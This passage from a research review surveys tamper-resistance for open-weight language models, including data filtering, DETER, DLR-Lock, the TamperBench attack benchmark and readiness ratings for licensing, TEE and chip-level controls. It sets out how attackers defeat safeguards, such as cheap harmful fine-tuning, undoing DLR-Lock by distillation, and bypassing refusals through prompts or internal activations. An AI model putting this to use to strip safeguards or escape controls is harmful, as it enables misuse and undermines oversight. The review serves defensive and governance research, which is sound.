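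O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The public version of this test was too easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than guessing on it.

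The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those defences but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, their models were weaker than others of the same size, so the result may not carry over to a leading model.

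The attack was small in absolute terms, using 0.055% as many tokens as the original training and taking about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. That would cost about $100 if each GPU rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

Deep Ignorance suggests that the harder part of retraining the model may be finding the right text. The test's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, so a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker needs or how good it has to be. If the first attacker shares the collection or the retrained model, later attackers also avoid that expense and work.

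Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and say that developers publish too little about their filters to explain the difference. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to fine-tune models built for biology to restore filtered abilities.

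### Giving the model a textbook

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A user can paste in such a passage or connect the model to a search tool.

The team blocked this by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The model with the combined defences failed even when it was given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

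O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could find the information directly. This seems too optimistic about novices, who may not know what to search for or how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than non-experts and that the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

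Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, neither of which takes special knowledge. A fraudulent email, for example, needs only ordinary writing skill, which no developer can filter out. Cybersecurity is also hard to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

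### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of up to about a billion weights on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the removed text, adjusting the weights to make its words less likely.

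They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as many as after filtering alone, so the method may become more effective as models get larger. It harmed the largest model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, slightly more than filtering did.

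But 2.09 million tokens is only about 15 novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the measures differ. A model can learn to imitate medical prose well before it can answer questions about medicine, so the two results can't be compared as amounts of protection.

### DLR-Lock: cheap to run, expensive to retrain

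DLR-Lock leaves the model's knowledge intact and makes every kind of fine-tuning require more computing resources. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues developed it at Apple and described it in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026). The method relies on a difference between running a model and training it.

Suppose a calculation multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3 to get 6, then multiplies the 6 by a weight of 4 to get 24. A program that only runs the model can discard the 6 after the second multiplication. A training program must also calculate how the answer would change if the second weight changed. The answer would rise by 6 for each unit added to that weight, so the training program has to store the 6. The more steps a calculation has, the more intermediate results training must store, while running the model requires only the latest one.

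DLR-Lock therefore replaces each multilayer perceptron, the part of a language model that TaylorMLP also targets, with a chain of about 140 much smaller steps. The chain has roughly as many weights as the original part. The developer makes the locked model in two stages:

1. Each chain learns separately to produce the same outputs as the part it replaces.
2. The developer joins the chains and trains them together until the whole model's predictions match the original's. This corrects small errors that add up from layer to layer.

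Sakamoto and colleagues locked three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The general-knowledge scores below come from a standard multiple-choice test, MMLU, and the fine-tuning used ordinary encyclopaedia text:

| Model | MMLU score before locking | MMLU score after locking | Extra computing to fine-tune, at least | Extra time with unoptimised software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 40.3% | 36.8% | 6.4 times | 109 times |
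| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 55.4% | 48.5% | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 73.0% | 58.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The figure of 6.4 is the product of two factors. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary small model to reach the locked model's best result. It also ran short of memory, so the attacker had to recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them, which adds a third to the computing (4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4). The figure of 109 overstates the attacker's lasting burden because it includes delays that better software could remove. The locked model never reached the ordinary model's best result.

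The loss of knowledge is the most serious drawback for honest users. On this test, locking reduced the largest model almost to the level of the unlocked model with 1.7 billion weights. Sakamoto and colleagues expect a larger training budget to narrow the gap, as it did on one measure for the smallest model. They also locked models they had trained themselves, reusing the original training text, and scores fell by no more than 2.9 percentage points on any test. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU before locking, so their scores on it could not have fallen much.

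Speed is a smaller problem. With custom software, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 22% longer to read a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, and 135% longer to read the same amount of text split into prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Shortening each chain to 35 steps cut these slowdowns to 4% and 24%.

Shortening the chain barely affected how many tokens an attacker needed. In a test on one of the team's own models, a single-step replacement required about as many tokens as a chain of 142. The unfamiliar design seems to make the model hard to teach, while a longer chain adds time and memory.

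### Attempts to get around the lock

Sakamoto and colleagues assumed that attackers know exactly how the lock works. One such attacker trained only small additions to the model, a common way to save memory. This was quicker than retraining the whole locked model but gave a worse result. If the attacker kept all the intermediate values, training needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, even though the model had only 0.6 billion weights. Changing the training schedule did not help either.

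A more promising attack runs the locking process in reverse and trains ordinary parts to imitate the chains. This took slightly more computing than creating the lock, and about 50 times as much as one ordinary fine-tuning run. Attackers without the text used for the locking recovered the model less efficiently. But an attacker has to do this only once. If fine-tuning the locked model costs k times as much as usual, unlocking it first saves computing when the number of planned runs, n, satisfies:

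n > 50 / (k − 1)

With k at 6.4, unlocking is worthwhile from the tenth run. In practice, a community benefits sooner, because one person can unlock the model and upload it for everyone else to fine-tune without the extra overhead.

The lock was also weaker on some tasks. When the team fine-tuned its own models on unsafe answers from a public dataset, the unlocked model matched the locked one's best result with 3.2 times fewer tokens at 0.6 billion weights, but only 1.9 times fewer at 8 billion. This experiment measured how well the models predicted unsafe answers, not whether they wrote more harmful answers themselves. On computer code, the locked models eventually did about as well as the unlocked ones.

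DLR-Lock imposes the same penalty on a hospital adapting a locked model to its records as on an abuser, so an attacker can't escape the penalty by disguising the training data. An earlier paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), proposed a method called TAR that was meant to block harmful retraining while still allowing fine-tuning for other purposes. The researchers checked this with economics texts.

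### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Developers of defences have often chosen their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, most with up to 8 billion weights. Other researchers had already added defences to five of these, all versions of one Llama model.

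Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, two imitated harmless customisation, and the ninth interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran. The team tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all, because a defence that stops an attack at one setting may fail at another.

Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied with a harmful request. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. This condition excluded some attacks that made models comply with everything but lose most of their ability.

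Every model failed against at least one attack, and each model's worst score was above 0.74. Even harmless customisation weakened the refusals. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so its size did not protect it.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Four barely changed the average score under malicious attack on the two fully post-trained models. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still allowed harmful answers. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The version of TAR that its developers released did better in the worst case, but its general test score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

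The defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. With adjusted settings, one defence reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that customises a model on data containing a few harmful examples. Against the full attack, scores still ended at 0.82 or higher with every defence in this part of the study.

These results concern models that contain harmful knowledge but are trained to refuse harmful requests. TamperBench did not test models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, which would lack that knowledge even if their refusals were removed.

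### Tampering without training

Someone who runs a model on their own machine may be able to get harmful answers without retraining it, because they control its standing instructions and can interfere with its internal calculations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) tested both methods on three models with 1 to 9 billion weights. One had learned safe behaviour during its original training, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard against harmful fine-tuning. Harmful answers increased substantially without any retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found several fine-tuning defences weak against simple attacks.

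This is a particular problem for DLR-Lock, which aims to preserve whatever the original model could do. If the model already contains dangerous knowledge, an attacker who gets past its refusals has no need to fine-tune it, so the lock does not stop them. The ICML study recommends that developers separately test attacks through prompts, internal calculations and retraining before they release a model. Filtering and a lock would complement each other, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge and the lock would make that harder. None of these studies tested that combination.

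### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that the work is worthwhile. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make this sufficiently difficult. Glarou and Jaggi also aim to make modification harder while keeping the model useful. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in *Deep Ignorance*, offers no hard guarantee but thinks that several measures together can meaningfully reduce the risk.

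The argument is sound only if the extra cost is large for the attacker in question and no equally capable model is available without the protection.

For a casual user, almost any need to retrain is enough, unless someone else has already uploaded a modified version.

Having to rent $100 of computing would hardly deter a skilled fine-tuner. Having to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, or get months of help from a biologist, would stop many people working alone. A lock could also deter them if it made fine-tuning require more computing power than their one machine has.

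A commercial host that sells customised models could lose its profit if each one cost six times as much. But a host with many customers would pay only once to unlock the model, so to deter it, unlocking would have to cost more than buying a licence or switching to another open model.

To deter a state, a defence would have to make modifying a model take about as much computing as training a comparable one. Sakamoto and colleagues exclude attackers with that much computing from their claims because such attackers could train a replacement instead of breaking the lock.

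## How ready the responses are, and why the ratings are low

AI companies refuse and suspend customers every day, but AI chips that stop working when a licence expires exist only as designs. Ansari rated the readiness of 40 such controls in two surveys published in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April) covers chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* (September) covers controls that act while a model is running. Ansari rated licensing access to a hosted model as ready to deploy, but Barnett and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, rated controls built into chips at "low technological readiness" because nobody had a working prototype. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the ratings assume different attackers.

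### How Ansari rated the controls

Ansari's scale has four points. A control is "currently deployable" if a major provider has the underlying technology in production. It is "near-term" if the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. "Requires R&D" means key components are missing and the control is about five to ten years away, and "speculative" means it is only an academic concept. In the April survey, which used the same labels slightly differently, a working prototype was enough for the top rating.

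The top rating means only that companies use the technology for some purpose, often billing or preventing abuse, so a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For the September survey, Ansari searched documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon by keyword without reading all of it (Amazon's user guide alone has about 4,800 pages). When a control fell between two ratings, Ansari chose the lower one.

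An engineer with no previous part in the project then rated seven of the 20 September controls, chosen at random, without seeing the first ratings. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, where the engineer was more cautious. Raters sometimes agree by luck, especially when most of the ratings are the same, so Ansari reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The raters agreed on 71.4% of the controls. Given how often each of them used each rating, chance alone would have produced 38.8%. In its simplest form, kappa is therefore:

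(0.714 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53

By convention that is moderate agreement. Ansari had decided in advance to use a version that penalises one-step differences less, which gives 0.74, or substantial agreement. With only seven controls, changing one rating would move that figure by about 0.13. The check included attestation and proofs of inference, and the raters agreed on both. It left out access licensing, certificates for individual answers, and every rating of how well the controls work against particular adversaries.

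### What is deployable and what still needs research

Licensing access to a hosted model is currently deployable. All four providers can identify a customer, limit what the account may do and withdraw its access, because the weights stay on servers they control. The rating therefore applies to closed models and to open-weight models used through a host. It does not apply to downloaded models such as Llama, because the developer has no control over the weights after the transfer.

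Attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) is rated near-term. Ansari found the hardware in production, but none of the four providers offered attestation through the ordinary interface to their models. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. The evidence for this rating did not include Google's on-premises Gemini servers, which already run a closed model inside confidential virtual machines.

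In April, Ansari had put TEE attestation in the research category. That rating applied a higher standard, which was protection that a regulator or treaty inspector could depend on. One of the reasons for it was that protection did not extend across several GPUs, which is no longer true of current hardware. Another was that attackers can learn secrets from a chip's timing and power use, which is still true.

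Two ways of checking a host still need research. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but they take far too much computation to use with a leading model. Certificates that would tie each answer to its input, the model's weights and the protected hardware exist only in academic work.

Off-switches built into chips and licences enforced by the chips themselves also require research. The development and rollout times Ansari cites total five and a half to eight years, which fits the scale's range of 5 to 10. Ansari gives remote disabling of chips a worse rating on political grounds, calling it speculative because many states would object.

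Engineers have worked out remote enforcement through hardware on paper but have not yet built it, so researchers can reasonably describe its readiness in different ways. Sastry and colleagues, also cited by Ansari, call it "highly speculative" and "unproven", while the designers of the guarantee processor are confident that some version of it is technically feasible.

### Ready against whom

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also rated the 20 controls against four kinds of adversary: a model's developer, the company or state hosting it, its users, and people who fine-tune it. Each kind has three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state. This gives 12 adversaries and 240 ratings, each of which is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

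The controls do best against ordinary users of a hosted service. Thirteen of the 20 controls are adequate against users with little capability, six against users with more, and three against users with a state's resources. None is adequate against a host with a state's resources, and 17 are inadequate. Such a host runs the model on its own machines, so nobody else can meter its use, filter its answers or close its account. Licensing, for example, is adequate against a weak host, partly effective against a stronger one and inadequate against one with a state's resources.

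Licensing can be deployable today and still have low readiness against leakage. A provider such as OpenAI can license access because it runs the model itself and wants the control to work. After a leak, the person running the model is often someone the developer wanted to exclude, who has no reason to keep the control in place.

Three controls keep a partial rating against a state that hosts the model: TEE attestation, signatures on a model's calls to outside tools, and limits on how many requests each customer may send. The rating for request limits seems too high where weights have leaked. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with its own data centres could serve its own agencies without one.

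Some of the ratings are hard to defend. For example, attestation is rated only partly effective against a low-capability host but adequate against a medium-capability one, and a stronger attacker should not be easier to stop. Ansari made these ratings alone. The overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single rating because it follows from who controls the machine.

People who fine-tune a model can defeat any control that depends on the model's own behaviour. A separate filter on a host's servers and the host's power to suspend accounts would still work after retraining, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without that host.

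The readiness ratings do not cover private use on a laptop. Ansari treats this as a gap in coverage, because nobody else can monitor a model that runs on someone's own machine without any outside service. In a related exercise, Ansari asked which controls would be central for different authorities, and identified ten for cloud platforms, seven for a national regulator and five for a group of cooperating states. The ten cloud platform controls have no effect when the model runs on a laptop.

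Ansari falls back on controls in the chips for these cases. The April survey put those controls in the research category. Most proposals for them concern data-centre hardware, so the people whom platforms can't reach would be the last ones covered.

### What other assessments add

The other assessments discussed here evaluate parts of the problem rather than giving a single rating for licence gating and protected inference as responses to leaked open weights. They largely agree on which parts are immature.

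In their 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues describe one alternative to encrypting a model. A developer could train selected abilities into separate modules and leave those modules out of the release, so there would be no key to steal. But researchers have shown this only at small scale, and, like locking abilities behind a key, it would give users less than the full model.

According to the framework, current safeguards in weights that people can modify typically fail across the range of changes a user can make, including fine-tuning, compressing the model and merging it with another. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness.

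According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that building safeguards more deeply into a model is promising but has so far been hard to do robustly. *Beyond the Binary* describes model-level safeguards as "early-stage and technically demanding". Casper and colleagues list durable safeguards and rigorous ways of testing them among the field's open problems.

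Filtering dangerous material out of training data gets the most favourable judgement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, relies mainly on *Deep Ignorance*, a study it took part in. It also reports that Anthropic used a similar method to reduce harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have said they are investigating filters, but outsiders don't know how the companies test them or how well they work.

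### Which kinds of leakage each response affects

A response can be ready for use and still have no effect on a particular kind of leakage. The sealed module and the chip licence do not exist yet, so their entries assume that they work as intended:

| Response | Theft from the developer | Copying from a restricted release | Forbidden use of a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract licence | Does nothing, because the thief never agreed to it | Delays copying, because recipients risk losing access or facing a claim | Prevents some use by large hosts, which have business to lose, but little by anonymous users |
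| State licence | Delays theft if it requires secure storage, and lets prosecutors charge the thief | Delays copying by excluding some recipients and threatening the others with penalties | Does nothing if it exempts published weights, as the 2025 US rule did |
| Key-locked file | Prevents use if the thief gets the file without the key | Delays copying, because a recipient with the key can save the unlocked weights | Does nothing, because the public copy needs no key |
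| TEE | Prevents most remote copying from a protected server, but only delays someone who can handle the machine | Delays copying, because the recipient must first defeat the hardware. Attestation detects some tampering | Does nothing, because people can run the public copy elsewhere |
| Sealed module | Prevents direct copying from the module and delays leaks through its answers | Prevents direct copying, but only delays a recipient who trains an imitation on the answers | Does nothing, because people can run the public copy elsewhere |
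| Chip licence | Does not stop the theft, but delays use by a thief without licensed chips | Does not stop copying, but delays use by anyone without licensed chips | Delays use on unlicensed chips, and does nothing on licensed ones because they run any model |

For models that are already public, the contract is the only one of these responses that has much effect today, and it works only on users whom the developer can find and sue. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary open releases rely solely on legal agreements to prevent misuse, and Sakamoto and colleagues add that such licences have no technical enforcement. Gomes calls the 2025 US export rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. That is fair for open-weight models, but the rule would have imposed real duties on companies holding the most powerful closed models if the government had not abandoned it before they had to comply.

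The technical locks mainly protect unpublished weights, and they do not protect even those during training. The sealed module would only run finished models, so the developer would have to train on other machines, where a thief could copy the weights before they were sealed.

Detecting a leak usually requires an extra measure, such as a fingerprint planted in each recipient's copy or a check for weights hidden in a server's answers. Tamper-resistant weights can make it slower or more expensive to add harmful abilities to a model after any of the three kinds of leakage, but they do not stop anyone from obtaining or running it.

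### What holds the responses back

The main obstacle to the sealed module is missing technology. Gekker and colleagues say that to protect against the most capable states, the module must exceed the existing US standard for cryptographic hardware and withstand attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic signals. Engineers therefore need a new specification before they can build it. More money and better design tools should help with this, but they would help less with replacing the chips already in use, which depends on how quickly owners buy new ones.

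Confidential GPUs are already on sale, but nobody has shown that they can withstand a hostile owner. According to Ansari, RAND found that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari has a similar concern about Petrie's off-switch. The transistor budget for its security blocks covers the licence check, but experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that resisting physical attacks takes considerably more space. Settling the question would require building such a chip and paying experts to attack it.

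Ansari argues that the hardware need not be perfect, but it should cost businesses and criminal groups more to defeat than to comply with, and it should provide evidence when a state tampers with it, as inspections do for nuclear material. This standard suits chip licences, because a state would have to alter thousands of chips one at a time to train a large model secretly, and inspectors might find some of them. It is much less suitable for protecting secret weights, because a state has to break into only one server and could have copied the weights to many other machines by the time an inspector noticed the damage.

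Some controls lack an institution to run them. An attestation is useful only if someone trustworthy checks it. Ansari considers attestation, proofs of inference and certificates for answers unworkable under pure industry self-regulation, because companies that write their own rules can't also be the independent checker. Under an agreement between states, attestation would become one of the main tools, since the members could set up a shared authority to verify it.

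To require licences in hardware, governments would also need leverage over chip makers. They have it now because very few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own industry. If it doesn't, governments could lose the power to make every manufacturer adopt the designs before the designs are finished.

It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published open-weight model for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to check identities and monitor use. Hugging Face already lets model owners approve downloads, so the technology for a basic check exists. But there is no rule on which models need a check and who must pay for it, and without a common rule users could move to a site that doesn't check.

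Further research will not achieve some of the aims. Nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied to their own disks, and a developer can't let people inspect and change every weight while keeping those weights secret. The answers of any useful model can be used to train an imitation, so a lock can make distillation slower or more expensive but can't rule it out. A readiness scale has no suitable category for such aims. Rating them "requires R&D" would imply that they are 5 to 10 years away, and even "speculative" would suggest that a breakthrough might make them possible.
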